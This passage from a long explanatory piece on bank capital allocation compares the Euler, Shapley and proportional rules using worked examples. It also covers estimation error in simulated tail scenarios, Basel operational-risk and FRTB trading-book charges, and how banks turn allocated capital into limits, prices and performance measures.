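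The Shapley shares fail this stricter test even in the three-line bank. A group with 90% of lines 1 and 2 and all of line 3 has a risk of 128.05, but its Shapley charges total 128.84. Its Euler charges total 127.99.

Kalkbrener (2005), in *An Axiomatic Approach to Capital Allocation*, reached the same rule without game theory. Under his diversification axiom, no position's charge exceeds its stand-alone risk. He also required the charge for a combination of positions to be the sum of their charges, and ruled out jumps in the charges when the portfolio changes slightly. If line i grows by a small fraction h, the enlarged bank can itself be treated as a position. Its charge is ρ(L) + hkᵢ, which cannot exceed its stand-alone risk, ρ(L + hLᵢ). The same holds when line i shrinks slightly and h is negative, and only the derivative satisfies both conditions.

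Two later papers describe when such an allocation is unique. *Pricing with coherent risk* covers normally distributed losses, for which the allocation is unique if the coherent measure depends only on the loss distribution. *On the Capital Allocation Problem for a New Coherent Risk Measure* (2013) gives conditions under which the allocation is unique and equals each part's risk contribution. Without such conditions, a range of allocations can qualify, as with the two identical sources in the previous section.

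The Shapley value also leads to the Euler rule if the bank divides its lines finely enough. Imagine cutting every line into thousands of pieces and adding the pieces in random order. When a piece of line 3 arrives, the pieces already present form something close to a miniature of the whole bank, so the piece adds risk at the rate that applies to the bank at that scale. Averaging over all the scales gives the Aumann-Shapley rule:

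share of line i = ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂uᵢ(λ, …, λ) dλ

For a risk measure that is homogeneous of degree 1, the rate is the same at every scale, so the average equals the Euler share. The two rules differ for variance, whose derivatives at full size add up to twice the total. These derivatives grow in proportion to λ, so averaging halves them to 13,000, 6,000 and 1,000, which add up to the total of 20,000.

Outside the homogeneous case, a rule can satisfy full allocation or no undercut without satisfying the other. *Capital allocation for cash-subadditive risk measures* (2023) studies measures for which adding a sure loss of 10 may raise the risk by less than 10. For these measures, the ordinary Aumann-Shapley rule allocates the total in full, while a penalised version satisfies the no-undercut condition.

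A practical weakness of the Shapley value is that it also depends on how the bank divides its positions into lines. If the bank splits line 1 into two identical halves on its organisation chart, their combined Shapley share rises from 84.0 to 85.6 and line 3's falls from 15.6 to 14.0, although the bank's positions have not changed. The Euler shares stay the same.

### When a share is negative

A negative share credits a line for reducing the bank's risk. The quarter-size line 3 from the previous section has an Euler share of −0.4 and a with-without contribution of −0.7, but its Shapley share is 2.9, again because some orders put it first.

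Scaringi and Bianchetti find the same pattern in a test with five normally distributed portfolios of equal size. Portfolio 2 has a correlation of −0.3 with each of the others, which have correlations of 0.3 with one another. The VaR at 99% is 5.78, so the proportional rule charges each portfolio 1.16. Portfolio 2's Shapley share is 73.4% lower than that, at about 0.31, and the other portfolios' shares are 18.4% higher. The covariance formula gives portfolio 2 an Euler share of −0.19. Its Shapley share is positive only because of the orders in which it comes first or second, since its contribution is negative whenever it joins two or more others. When portfolio 4 also offsets the others, Shapley charges both hedges 71.4% less than the proportional rule and the other three portfolios 47.7% more.

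Negative shares are awkward in practice. A line that earns a profit and also lowers risk has a negative return on its capital, so it looks like the worst line in the bank. A manager also cannot use a negative amount as a risk limit. Denault hoped that such cases would be rare. In 2020, Liu proposed counting each negative contribution in the Shapley average as zero, or as a positive number of the same size, but the shares then no longer add up to the total.

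Scaringi and Bianchetti propose two ways to remove negative shares while preserving the total. Suppose a total of 100 is divided into shares of 70, 50 and −20. The first method sets the negative share to zero and scales down the others, which gives 58.3, 41.7 and 0. This removes the reward for hedging. The second replaces −20 with 20 and scales down all three shares, which gives 50, 35.7 and 14.3. This charges a business line for hedging, and charges it more the better it hedges, so the method makes sense only when the negative share is small enough to be noise.

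### The rules on a real trading book

Scaringi and Bianchetti then apply the rules to a realistic trading book with hundreds of thousands of financial instruments, organised into 4 desks at the top level, 12 below them and 24 at the bottom. They use the Basel 2.5 market-risk rules, which base capital on the 99% VaR over the latest 250 days plus a stressed VaR from the portfolio's worst 250-day period. They leave out a further charge for defaults and downgrades because it would take too long to recalculate.

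Among the top four desks, desk 4 has the largest stand-alone risk, so it receives the largest proportional charge. But in the stressed period its gains and losses tend to offset those of desks 1 and 3, and its with-without contribution is negligible, so its Shapley charge is smaller. Desk 2 receives a tiny negative share, and negative shares become more common lower down, where each desk holds a less diversified set of positions.

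They repeat the exercise for the book's equity positions under the Fundamental Review of the Trading Book (FRTB), the rules they expect to replace Basel 2.5 from January 2027. Here a regulatory formula calculates risk from how much each position's value changes with share prices. Desk 3 receives the largest charge under both the proportional rule and Shapley, but Shapley moves part of it to the other desks. Only one small portfolio has a negative share, of −0.1%.

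The computation needed for exact Shapley shares rises steeply with the number of desks. A program that calculates each term separately needs n × 2ⁿ⁻¹ risk calculations for n desks, which is 32 for 4 desks, 24,576 for 12 and 201,326,592 for 24. Storing each group's risk for reuse would reduce the last figure to about 17 million, but the number of groups still doubles with every extra desk. Scaringi and Bianchetti estimate that 24 portfolios would take an ordinary laptop 3.8 hours with 250 loss scenarios and 4.7 days with 10,000.

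For the 24 desks they therefore use a Monte Carlo method, averaging over a random sample of orders. The shares add up exactly in any sample because they do so in every order, and the error shrinks with the square root of the number of orders. They use 5,000 random orders and pair each with its reverse to reduce the error, which takes about 240,000 risk calculations.

The procedure as printed seems to contain a mistake. At each step it averages the risk added in an order with the risk added in the reverse order, and credits the result to the desk from the original order, although a different desk usually occupies that place in the reverse. Applied literally to the three-line bank, the procedure converges to 65.6, 44.5 and 31.4 instead of 84.0, 41.8 and 15.6. The mistake may be only in the write-up, but the test that compares the Monte Carlo shares with a known answer couldn't reveal it, because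 that test uses 20 identical, independent portfolios, whose true shares are equal. The exact results for 4 and 12 desks are unaffected.

Scaringi and Bianchetti conclude that Shapley is the best compromise between simplicity, mathematical properties, the representation of risk and computing effort. Their test on a real book is weak evidence against Euler allocation itself, because they use two approximations to the Euler VaR shares and report that neither comes close to the exact rule. In their simpler tests with ES, the direct Euler formula converged to the right answer.

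They also don't test whether the shares correctly show which lines to grow, which is the main argument for Euler. Suppose line 3 of the three-line bank expects a profit of 1.2. It earns 7.7% on its Shapley share, less than the bank's 10.04%, yet growing it by 10% would raise the bank's return to 10.07%. It earns 17% on its Euler share, which correctly indicates that growing it would help. Euler shares are also consistent across levels, since a desk's share always equals the sum of its sub-desks' shares. Shapley shares calculated separately at each level usually aren't, and Scaringi and Bianchetti adjust them to agree. Shapley is a reasonable choice for a bank that wants mostly positive VaR charges for a fixed set of desks, but a bank deciding where to expand has better reason to use Euler.

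### Shares of capital and shares of losses

A line's share of capital can differ from its expected share of the losses in a bad year, even under the Euler rule. Mohammed and Furman (2026), in *A tale of two allocations*, compare the two:

capital share of line i = E[Lᵢ | tail] / E[L | tail]

loss share of line i = E[Lᵢ / L | tail]

where the tail is the set of cases in which the bank's loss exceeds its VaR. Suppose the tail contains two equally likely cases. In one the bank loses 100, half of it in line A. In the other it loses 900, of which line A loses 810, or 90%. Line A's average loss is 430 out of 500, a capital share of 86%. Its loss share is the average of 50% and 90%, which is 70%. The capital share is higher because the larger loss counts for more, and line A dominates that loss.

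The gap between the two shares equals the covariance, within the tail, between the bank's loss and the line's proportion of that loss, divided by the bank's average tail loss. The two shares are equal at every tail level exactly when the line's expected proportion is the same for every size of tail loss. For independent normal losses, a line's capital share is the larger of the two when its ratio of expected loss to variance is lower than the bank's. In the extreme tail, the two shares approach the same limit under all the standard models.

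Both are Euler shares, though of different risk measures. The capital share comes from ES, which averages the tail losses and is 500 in the example. The loss share comes from the geometric tail expectation, which takes their geometric mean and is 300. Earlier work that Mohammed and Furman cite interprets the loss share as the allocation that maximises profit. Because both are Euler shares, the arguments of Tasche, Denault and Kalkbrener don't settle whether line A should bear 86% or 70%. That depends on whether the bank wants a loss of 900 to count nine times as much as a loss of 100 when it divides the total.

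## How are the shares estimated, and how far can they be trusted?

Line A's two shares were calculated from a tail with two known cases. A real bank doesn't know its tail, so it has to model its losses, simulate bad years with the model and estimate the Euler shares from those years. The shares can therefore be wrong even when the formulas are right.

### From a model to a table of bad years

The bank first chooses a loss distribution for each line by fitting a curve to past losses or, where it has few, by asking experts. It then specifies how the lines' losses move together. The simplest way is to use a matrix of correlations, as in the three-line bank. The matrix describes the dependence completely if the losses are jointly normal.

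Credit models usually assume that each borrower's financial health depends partly on a common factor, the state of the economy, and partly on the borrower's own luck. A borrower defaults when its health falls below a threshold. Tasche applies such a model to a large portfolio of loans, each with a 1% probability of default, where the economy accounts for a fifth of the variation in borrowers' health. In the worst year in a thousand for the economy, 14.6% of the loans default.

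A copula can join loss distributions of any shape, because it links percentiles instead of amounts. In symbols,

P(L₁ ≤ x₁, …, Lₙ ≤ xₙ) = C(F₁(x₁), …, Fₙ(xₙ))

where Fᵢ(xᵢ) is the probability that line i loses at most xᵢ, and C is the copula. To simulate a year, the computer draws a linked set of percentiles, such as the 98th for line 1 and the 90th for line 2, and looks up the loss at that percentile in each line's own distribution. Targino, Peters and Shevchenko (2015), in *Sequential Monte Carlo Samplers for capital allocation under copula-dependent risk models*, use copulas to allocate capital for operational risk, which covers losses from causes such as fraud and system failures.

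The computer simulates many years, adds up the lines' losses in each one and sorts the years by the total. Suppose a bank simulates the three-line bank for 200 years, and these are the seven worst (a negative loss is a profit):

| Rank | Line 1 | Line 2 | Line 3 | Bank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 255 | 140 | 15 | 410 |
| 2 | 190 | 165 | −5 | 350 |
| 3 | 230 | 60 | 40 | 330 |
| 4 | 150 | 125 | 30 | 305 |
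| 5 | 215 | 95 | −15 | 295 |
| 6 | 135 | 110 | 40 | 285 |
| 7 | 205 | 55 | 15 | 275 |

ES over the worst 2.5% of cases uses the first five years. The lines' average losses in those years are 208, 117 and 13, which sum to the bank's average loss of 338. The exact shares are 214.9, 99.2 and 16.5, so five years give a rough estimate.

VaR at 97.5% is 285, because the bank loses 285 or less in 195 of the 200 years. Under the VaR formula, each line's share is its average loss over the years in which the bank loses exactly 285. There is only one such year, so the estimated shares are that year's losses of 135, 110 and 40. If the fifth-ranked year had been at the boundary instead, the shares would have been 215, 95 and −15, and line 3 would have received a credit instead of a charge.

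Simulating more years makes the estimate of VaR more precise, but still only one simulated year has a loss equal to that estimate. Targino and colleagues note that the bank's loss has a small but positive probability of exceeding VaR and zero probability of equalling it exactly. For this reason, Tasche explains, a bank can put simulated data straight into the formulas for standard deviation and ES, but not into the one for VaR.

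### How few scenarios there are

In 100,000 simulated years, only 100 lie beyond the 99.9% level. The three-line bank's ES share for line 3 at that level is 23.8, but line 3's loss in those bad years typically differs from its average by about 39. The standard error, or typical error, of an average over 100 such years is 39/√100, or about 4, which is a sixth of the share. Line 1's standard error is about 5, on a share of 309.5. The shares of the lines that diversify the bank best therefore have the largest errors relative to their size. Halving the errors takes four times as many simulated years.

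There is even less data for estimating VaR shares, because only about 5 of the 100,000 years have a total loss within $1 million of the bank's VaR of $437 million.

Banks often have far fewer scenarios for their trading desks, because many use historical simulation, which applies the market movements of past days to today's portfolio. Aichele, Cialenco and colleagues (2026), in *Expected shortfall estimation and capital coverage under overlapping scenarios*, cite a 2024 exercise in which 71% of the banks that reported their VaR method used it. A year has about 250 trading days, so the worst 2.5% is 6.25 days. The simplest estimator gives each of the six worst days a weight of 0.16 and the seventh 0.04, so one unusual day can determine 16% of a desk's estimated share.

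The regulatory calculation covers losses over ten days, and banks usually obtain these from daily data with overlapping windows, such as days 1 to 10 and days 2 to 11, which share nine days. For normal losses, Aichele and colleagues calculate that 250 overlapping windows give an ES estimate only as precise as about 57 independent observations would. The estimates also tend to be too low, by about 5% for normal losses and 19% for the most heavy-tailed distribution they tested. On market data, they found that capital estimated from overlapping windows covered the average later loss in roughly the worst 5% of cases, instead of the intended worst 2.5%.

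They studied total ES, not how it is divided among desks, but each desk's share is an average over the same few windows. If most of those windows come from one bad fortnight, the shares mainly show which desks lost money in that fortnight.

### Getting more out of the simulation

For VaR, the usual remedy is to average over years close to the boundary. Averaging the years ranked fifth to seventh in the table gives shares of 185, 86.7 and 13.3, compared with exact VaR shares of 180.2, 83.2 and 13.9.

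Kernel smoothing does this more carefully, with weights that decline with distance from the boundary:

share of line i = Σₖ wₖ Lᵢₖ / Σₖ wₖ, with wₖ = φ((VaR − Lₖ) / b)

Lᵢₖ is line i's loss in simulated year k, Lₖ is the bank's loss in that year, and φ is the bell curve. The bandwidth b determines how close to VaR the bank's loss must be for a year to count. If b is too small, a few years dominate the average, and if it is too large, the average includes years with quite different total losses. For roughly normal losses, a common rule of thumb is b = 0.9 × σ × N^(−1/5), where N is the number of simulated years. For the three-line bank with 100,000 simulated years, b is 12.7, and the bank's loss is within 12.7 of VaR in about 60 of them.

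Tasche shows that the smoothed shares are exact Euler shares for the same bank with a little independent noise added to its loss, so they keep their link with return on risk capital. They don't add up exactly to the VaR estimate, but Tasche reports that the gap is usually small in practice.

In importance sampling, the computer draws simulated years from an altered distribution in which large losses are common, then weights each year to correct for the change. A year that is ten times as likely under the altered distribution as under the true one counts for a tenth as much in the averages.

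Holden tested importance sampling on a portfolio of 90 assets in three groups of 30 identical assets. Identical assets have identical true shares, so the spread of the estimates within a group shows the error. Plain simulation with a million scenarios produced 3,200 scenarios with losses close to VaR, and the estimated shares in the lowest-risk group averaged 0.038 with a standard deviation of 0.018. Importance sampling produced 40,000 scenarios with losses close to VaR. Holden infers that it may be ten times as efficient, but the standard deviation fell only to 0.016 in the lowest-risk group and rose slightly in the highest-risk group.

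Holden's preferred method, Markov chain Monte Carlo, starts from one scenario whose total loss equals VaR. It then repeatedly raises one asset's loss and lowers another's by the same amount, which keeps the total at VaR, and accepts or rejects each change so that scenarios appear in proportion to their probabilities. The standard deviations of its estimates were about 40% to 50% larger than with plain simulation, but it used a tenth of the computation. For equal computation, that is about a fivefold improvement, well short of the hundredfold that Holden suggests.

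Targino and colleagues move simulated scenarios in stages towards the rare event. Muromachi, in *Improved estimation methods for value-at-risk, expected shortfall and risk contributions*, uses an analytic approximation to the loss distribution because simulation is so imprecise.

### How unstable are the shares in tests?

Yamai and Yoshiba (2002), in *Comparative Analyses of Expected Shortfall and Value-at-Risk*, found that ES, unlike VaR, is easy to divide among risk factors, but that it needs a larger sample than VaR for the same accuracy. Tasche reports that they also found the estimated Euler shares very volatile under both measures. The sample-size disadvantage may not matter much for regulation, which pairs ES over the worst 2.5% of cases with VaR at 99%. Aichele and colleagues found that ES estimates usually had the smaller typical error at these levels.

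*Static and dynamic risk capital allocations with the Euler rule* (Boonen, 2019) contains the clearest test of the shares themselves. Three divisions have normally distributed losses with the same standard deviation, 16% of a division's value per year. Divisions 1 and 2 have a correlation of 0.5 with each other and −0.5 with division 3. The firm's VaR at 99.5% is 58.3, and the exact Euler shares are 29.1, 29.1 and 0. Boonen simulated 10,000 daily losses, equivalent to 40 years of data, scaled them up to yearly losses and estimated the shares from the single day whose firm-wide loss set the VaR estimate. He repeated this 10,000 times.

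The estimates varied widely. Even among days with a total loss of exactly 58.3, division 3's loss has a standard deviation of 16, so about a third of the estimates of its share, which should be zero, are off by more than 16. The proportional rule gave steady answers but charged division 3 the same 19.4 as the others. Boonen also recalculated the shares once a year for ten years, each time adding a year of data and dropping the oldest. The Euler shares changed a lot from year to year, although the simulated business stayed the same.

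Boonen doubts that a longer history would help much, since the rule would still select a single day. That is a weakness of this estimator, as a kernel estimate would use more days near the boundary as the history grew. His other results also suggest that the estimator is the problem. ES shares had much smaller errors than VaR shares, though they were still more volatile than proportional shares. Fitting a normal distribution to the data and calculating the shares by formula also reduced the errors, but a bank whose losses have heavier tails would then underestimate the capital it needs.

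Some of the instability would remain even if the shares were calculated exactly. Boonen gives the example of a line that almost exactly hedges another. Line 1 has a VaR of 2.58, and line 2's loss is always −δ times line 1's. If δ is 0.99, line 1's share is 2.58 and line 2's is −2.55. If δ is 1.01, the shares are −2.58 and 2.60. The total is 0.03 in both cases, but a 2% change in the hedge's size reverses both signs, so a small measurement error could do the same.

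Estimation error can also move the whole charge between Holden's two sources from the second section. Each has a 0.75% chance of failing in a year, and B bears the entire 99% VaR of 100, although A loses twice as much when it fails. If a bank estimates the VaR and its allocation from 1,000 simulated years, there is about a 14% chance that A fails in more than ten of them, which raises the estimated VaR to 200 and assigns all of it to A. There is also about a 12% chance that ten or fewer years contain any failure, which makes the estimated VaR 0.

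A riskier position can still be right to have a smaller share, though. In another of Holden's examples, one position gains whenever a second loses, and loses twice as much as the second gains. The first is riskier by itself, but the portfolio holds three units of the second, so the first is a hedge. Holden argues that its negative share should be kept.

### Errors that more computing does not reduce

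With 100,000 simulated years, the two errors in the simulation of A and B nearly disappear. But if the bank estimated the 0.75% from a record of 1,000 years, the true probability for A could easily be slightly above 1%. In that case A should bear the whole charge, and a longer simulation would not correct the error, because it would still use 0.75%.

Running more simulations does not correct an error in the assumed dependence between lines. If the three-line bank's experts put the correlation between lines 1 and 3 at 0.25 instead of 0, line 3's share rises from 7.1 to 13.5. The bank can make the simulation error in that share as small as it likes under either assumption.

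The choice of copula matters even when the correlation is right. Suppose two lines have a correlation of 0.5 and are joined by either a normal copula or a t copula with four degrees of freedom, which makes joint extremes more common. In 250 days, both lines would exceed their 95% levels on about 3 days under the normal copula and 4 under the t copula, so a year of data could hardly distinguish them. In 100,000 simulated years, both lines exceed their 99.9% levels in about 5 years under the normal copula and 26 under the t copula. Historical simulation uses past days as they happened, so it doesn't require choosing a copula, but it can't include a joint failure that hasn't happened yet.

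If a bank knows the loss distribution of each business line but nothing about the dependence between them, it can only place the VaR of the total within a range. *Model Uncertainty and VaR Aggregation* (Embrechts, Puccetti and Rüschendorf, 2013) calculates the limits of that range. In one example, there are eight losses, each of which exceeds x with a probability of 1/(1 + x)². Each loss has a VaR of 30.6 at 99.9%, and the eight VaRs sum to 245. The VaR of the total can be anywhere from 30.6 to 465, depending on how the losses are related.

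The upper limit is nearly twice the sum because VaR can be higher than it is under perfect dependence. If all eight lines have their worst years together, the total loss in the worst 0.1% of years averages 498 but ranges from 245 to far higher amounts, and VaR is the smallest of these totals. If the losses within those years are rearranged so that when one line has a huge loss, the others have losses close to their own VaRs, the average is still 498, but the totals are much more even and the smallest rises to 465. ES is subadditive, so its worst case is the sum of the separate ES figures, 498.

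The range of 30.6 to 465 is an extreme case, since a bank usually knows something about how its business lines move together. But knowledge about ordinary years narrows it less than one might hope, because the range depends on the worst 0.1% of years.

### When regulators let banks model rare losses

Regulators tried this kind of modelling on a large scale in the Basel II rules of 2004. Under the rules' Advanced Measurement Approach, banks could use their own models to set their capital for operational risk, with their supervisor's approval. The capital had to cover a year's losses with 99.9% confidence. The rules divided losses into 56 categories by combining eight business lines with seven types of event, such as external fraud or damage to physical assets. Targino and colleagues explain that a bank could hold less than the sum of the capital for each category if the regulator approved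 its model of the dependence between them. This gave banks a reason to model dependence carefully, but also to prefer models with a large diversification benefit.

A loss at the 99.9% level occurs about once in a thousand years, but the rules required only five years of a bank's own loss data. Banks added data on other banks' losses and experts' estimates of possible disasters, and each bank combined them in its own way. Catastrophic AI risk would be even harder to estimate because it has no record of losses.

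The assumed shape of the tail can change the result several times over. Suppose a bank has lost more than $10 million in one of the past ten years, and so puts the probability of a loss above x, for any x over 10, at 10% × (10/x)ᵃ. The exponent a describes how quickly larger losses become rarer, and one large loss in ten years says almost nothing about it:

| Assumed exponent a | VaR at 99.9% ($ million) |
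|---|---|
| 2 | 100 |
| 1.5 | 215 |
| 1.2 | 464 |

In 2016 the Basel Committee proposed withdrawing the approach, and it did so in its final Basel III reforms of December 2017. It argued that the models were complex, and that the variety of modelling practices had made banks' capital figures hard to compare and weakened confidence in them. It also noted that in the years after the financial crisis, some banks' losses from misconduct and poor controls exceeded their operational-risk capital. It replaced the models with a single formula based on a bank's income and its average operational losses over the previous ten years.

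Banks objected that the formula responds mostly to a bank's size and past losses, so a bank that improves its controls waits years for a lower capital requirement. They also said the models had given them a reason to collect loss data and study their own weak points. In *Should the Advanced Measurement Approach be Replaced with the Standardised Measurement Approach for Operational Risk?* (2016), Peters and Shevchenko, two of Targino's co-authors, found with Hassani and Chapelle that the proposed formula could itself be unstable and insensitive to risk, and that it could require more capital from a merged bank than from its parts separately. They wanted regulators to keep the models and standardise them.

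These criticisms of the formula are fair, but the problem in the table remains because ten years of losses aren't enough to determine whether $100 million or $464 million is right. If regulators had told every bank to use an exponent of 1.5, the figures would have been comparable but might all have been wrong. The withdrawal applies only to minimum capital requirements, so banks may still use such models for their own economic capital, as Deutsche Bank does for operational risk.

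## How do banks use the shares, and what makes them binding?

A bank that calculates economic capital for internal use, as Deutsche Bank does, also needs its lenders and traders to act on the shares. The process starts when the board decides how much risk the bank will take, and it can end with a trader having to sell a position.

### From the board to the trading desk

The Financial Stability Board's *Principles for An Effective Risk Appetite Framework* (2013) set out how international regulators want this to work. Risk appetite is the total amount and types of risk a bank is willing to take. Risk capacity is the most it could take without breaching a constraint such as its regulatory capital requirement. A bank's directors approve the risk appetite, and the chief executive, chief risk officer and chief financial officer translate it into risk limits for business lines, subsidiaries and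 types of risk.

Suppose the directors of the three-line bank cap total risk at 150. The total is now 141.4, and line 3's managers ask to double the line's size, which would raise the total to 153.6. The Financial Stability Board mentions that a bank can make room for such a request by increasing its risk capacity, reducing risk in another line, or transferring a limit that another line isn't using. If the bank chooses to reduce risk elsewhere, it can use the Euler rates to find where a cut lowers the total most. With line 3 doubled, each 1% cut in line 1 lowers the total by about 0.85, and each 1% cut in line 2 lowers it by 0.35. Shrinking line 1 by 4.3% would bring the total down to 150.

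Euler shares are awkward as limits because changes in other lines can move a line's share, as the second section showed, so a manager could break a limit without making a new loan. A limit on stand-alone risk avoids this problem but doesn't control the total. Suppose the bank sets stand-alone limits of 106, 64 and 42, which let every line grow by 6%. If every line grows to its limit, the total is 150 at today's correlations. If the correlation between lines 1 and 3 then rises to 0.5, the total becomes 164, though no line has broken its limit. A bank therefore has to watch the total as well as the limits, and the Financial Stability Board gives both jobs to the chief risk officer.

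When a line exceeds its limit, its head should promptly tell the chief risk officer and senior management, and act to reduce the risk. If the breach could push the whole bank past its risk appetite, the chief risk officer takes it to the chief executive and the directors. The chief executive should have a policy for telling the supervisor about serious breaches, and internal auditors check that the lines report them.

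PwC's *Risk Appetite Framework* (2017), based on a survey of banks, found marked differences in how banks implemented risk appetite frameworks and connected them to other decisions. In 2009 the Basel Committee found that some banks held every line to its original allocation for the whole budget period, while others moved capital between lines during the year, sometimes once a line had used a set proportion of its allocation. Banks that gave their division heads more freedom tended to let them subdivide the capital themselves.

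### Prices, performance and pay

Lenders can sometimes charge less than the minimum interest rate implied by a loan's share of capital, for instance to keep a customer who is profitable in other ways. But the Basel Committee found that such exceptions generally needed approval from more senior managers.

Besides the return on allocated capital, banks measure performance by shareholder value added, which is a line's profit minus a charge for its capital. If the three lines again expect profits of 8, 5 and 2 and the owners want a 10% return on capital, the Euler shares give values of −1.2, 0.8 and 1.3. These sum to 0.9, which is the bank's profit of 15 minus 10% of its total capital of 141.4, only because the Euler shares add up to that total. Some banks require the same return from every line, while others require more from riskier lines. Requiring more can count risk twice, because a riskier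 line already has a larger share of the capital.

The shares have had the least influence on pay. According to the Basel Committee, managers took most interest in the allocation when it affected their incentives, yet setting pay ranked low among banks' uses of economic capital. Budgeting was a much more common use. In a 2005 survey that the Committee cites, 64% of respondents named the difficulty of building economic capital into management decisions as a barrier, and only 14% named a lack of support from senior management.

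### Which rule, and which capital?

There is little evidence on how many banks use the Euler rule. The near-agreement that Holden reported is among researchers. Schulze (2018), of the Italian bank UniCredit, wrote in *Capital allocation under the FRTB regime via marginal measures* that banks use Euler shares, with-without contributions, stand-alone figures or a mixture. ActiveViam sells software for the Euler calculation, and its documentation, *Euler capital allocation*, describes how to divide a regulatory charge among desks, either by differentiating the formula exactly or by changing each desk slightly and recalculating. The software is evidence that some banks want the calculation, but not of how many act on it.

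Banks have also changed which measure of capital they divide. Economic capital, a bank's own calculation of what it needs, was the natural choice while it exceeded the regulatory requirement. If a bank calculates that it needs 141 but regulators require 171, the owners must provide whatever capital an extra loan adds to the 171. Scaringi and Bianchetti report that the tougher requirements after 2008 pushed banks to consider each unit's use of capital as well as its expected profit. JPMorgan Chase's annual report for 2023 says the bank allocates equity to its businesses using regulatory risk weights, the surcharge on globally important banks and a simulation of losses in a severe stress.

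This reduces the role of Euler allocation. As the second section explained, the Basel charges for loans add up, so lending leaves no diversification benefit to divide. The rules for trading do recognise some diversification, so the benefit there has to be divided.

### Partial credit in the trading book

The trading book holds the positions that a bank intends to sell or that hedge such positions. Under the FRTB, the newer trading-book rules from the third section, a bank with its supervisor's approval can use its own model to calculate the main part of the charge. The model assigns market movements to five categories: interest rates, exchange rates, share prices, credit spreads (the extra interest that riskier borrowers pay) and commodity prices. The charge is

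charge = w × ES(all) + (1 − w) × [ES(rates) + ES(currencies) + ES(shares) + ES(credit) + ES(commodities)]

ES(all) is the expected shortfall when all the categories move together, and each of the other terms is the expected shortfall when only that term's category moves. The Basel standard sets w at 0.5, so a bank gets full credit for diversification within a category and half credit for diversification between categories.

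Suppose a trading book has exposures only to interest rates, share prices and credit spreads, with ES figures of 100, 60 and 40 and the same correlations as in the three-line bank. ES(all) is 141.4, the sum is 200, and the charge is halfway between them, at 170.7. Schulze notes that every term is homogeneous of degree 1, so Euler's theorem applies to the whole formula. Each share is then a weighted average in the same way:

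| Category | Stand-alone ES | Euler share of ES(all) | Euler share of the charge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interest rates | 100 | 91.9 | 96.0 |
| Share prices | 60 | 42.4 | 51.2 |
| Credit spreads | 40 | 7.1 | 23.5 |
| Total | 200 | 141.4 | 170.7 |

A desk that trades in several categories receives half its share of ES(all) plus half the sum of its shares of the separate categories.

Credit spreads bear 14% of the charge, compared with 5% of ES(all). If the credit exposure were a quarter as large, its share of ES(all) would be −0.4, meaning it reduced the book's risk, but its share of the charge would be 4.8. A desk held to its regulatory share would then have a reason to drop a hedge that makes the bank safer. Regulators have some justification for limiting the diversification benefit between categories, because it depends on correlations that may not last through a crisis. But the limit means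 the shares no longer correctly measure what each position adds to the bank's risk.

The ES figures in the formula are themselves composites. The bank must measure losses over a past period of market stress, but many of today's instruments have no prices from that time. It therefore calculates a stressed ES using only the market variables with a long enough history, and scales it up:

ES = stressed ES, limited variables × (current ES, all variables / current ES, limited variables)

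When a formula multiplies or divides risk measures, Euler's rule adds or subtracts each desk's percentages of them. A desk's percentage of the result is its percentage of the stressed ES, plus its percentage of the current ES with all variables, minus its percentage of the current ES with limited variables. A desk with 20%, 30% and 25% of these therefore gets 25% of the result. The percentages add up to 100% across the desks, because 100 + 100 − 100 = 100. The rules also separate positions by how long they take to sell, so a bank may need up to 90 loss distributions. But Schulze notes that once the bank has calculated the total, each desk's Euler share takes less computing than its stand-alone charge.

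The main charge is the larger of the latest day's figure and a multiple of the average over 60 business days. Schulze first calculates which is larger for the whole bank, then divides that one. When the multiple of the average is larger, a desk that sells everything today is rewarded slowly for cutting risk, because its share falls only gradually over the next 60 business days.

Where market data are too sparse for the model, the bank adds up losses from separate stress tests, mostly with no credit for diversification. Each desk bears its own losses in those tests.

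The charge for defaults uses VaR at 99.9%. Because the exact Euler shares of VaR are unstable, Schulze divides the charge in proportion to ES shares at 99.738%, the level at which ES equals that VaR when losses are normally distributed. With a million simulated scenarios, each share is then an average over the worst 2,620. Holden warned against combining a VaR charge with ES shares because it can give the wrong signal about which positions to grow. For a quarterly charge to desks that don't plan to change their mix much, the stability is probably worth that risk.

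These rules are not yet in force everywhere. Canada and Japan had applied them by the end of 2024, and Switzerland followed in January 2025. The European Union has postponed them to January 2027, so in late 2026 its banks still calculate trading capital under Basel 2.5. Britain chose the same date but delayed the rules for internal models by a further year. American regulators proposed a version in 2023 but had not adopted a final one by the end of 2025.

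### Does a bank need to divide its capital at all?

In *Capital Allocation for Insurance Companies*, Gründl and Schmeiser (2007) argue that allocating capital usually doesn't help insurers. Responding to Myers and Read's allocation method, they show that an insurer can price its contracts in the same framework without allocating any capital. They add that if holding capital is costly, allocation can even lead to the wrong prices. For deciding which lines to expand, they prefer net present value, which is today's value of everything a decision brings in minus today's value of everything it costs.

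The three-line bank supports the argument. Doubling line 3 adds 12.2 to total risk. If capital costs 10%, the increase costs 1.2 a year and brings in an extra profit of 2, so the bank should do it. Head office can work this out from total risk before and after the doubling, without any shares. Using line 3's Euler share of 7.1 would have understated the cost at 0.7.

But head office can't recalculate the bank's capital for each of the thousands of loans its staff consider. For a small loan, the Euler share almost exactly equals the change in the bank's total capital, and a loan officer can use it without knowing about the other lines. Full allocation is also useful because, if every line earns at least the cost of its Euler share, the bank covers the cost of all 141.4 of its capital. If the lines earned only the cost of their with-without contributions, the cost of the remaining 28.1 would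 not be covered. Gründl and Schmeiser are right about large, one-off decisions, for which Merton and Perold's with-without figures were already the better guide. Their argument also has little bearing on limits, which a bank needs even when its prices are right.

Bauer and Zanjani (2016), in *The Marginal Cost of Risk, Risk Measures, and Capital Allocation*, question how the risk measure is chosen before capital is allocated. A bank picks a measure for convenience, differentiates it and calls the result the cost of risk, although nothing ensures that the firm bears that cost. They start instead from a profit-maximising firm whose customers dislike the risk that it will default. They calculate what each extra exposure costs this firm, then look for the risk measure whose derivatives equal those costs. That measure is a weighted average of the regulator's measure, a new measure that reflects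 how much the customers mind a default, and VaR, which comes from the shareholders' interests.

This is an objection to arbitrary risk measures, not to the Euler rule, since the costs are still derivatives. It also supports the banks that have switched to dividing regulatory capital, as long as the regulator's requirement determines how much capital they hold. A bank that holds more than the requirement to reassure its customers would get the wrong costs from the regulator's formula.

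### What makes a share binding

A capital allocation is only a calculation, and it binds a bank's business lines partly because one company owns them all. If line 3's growth means that line 1 must shrink by 4.3%, the chief executive can order the cut, and line 1's manager can object but can't refuse. Nobody has to negotiate compensation, because the same shareholders give up part of line 1's profit and receive line 3's.

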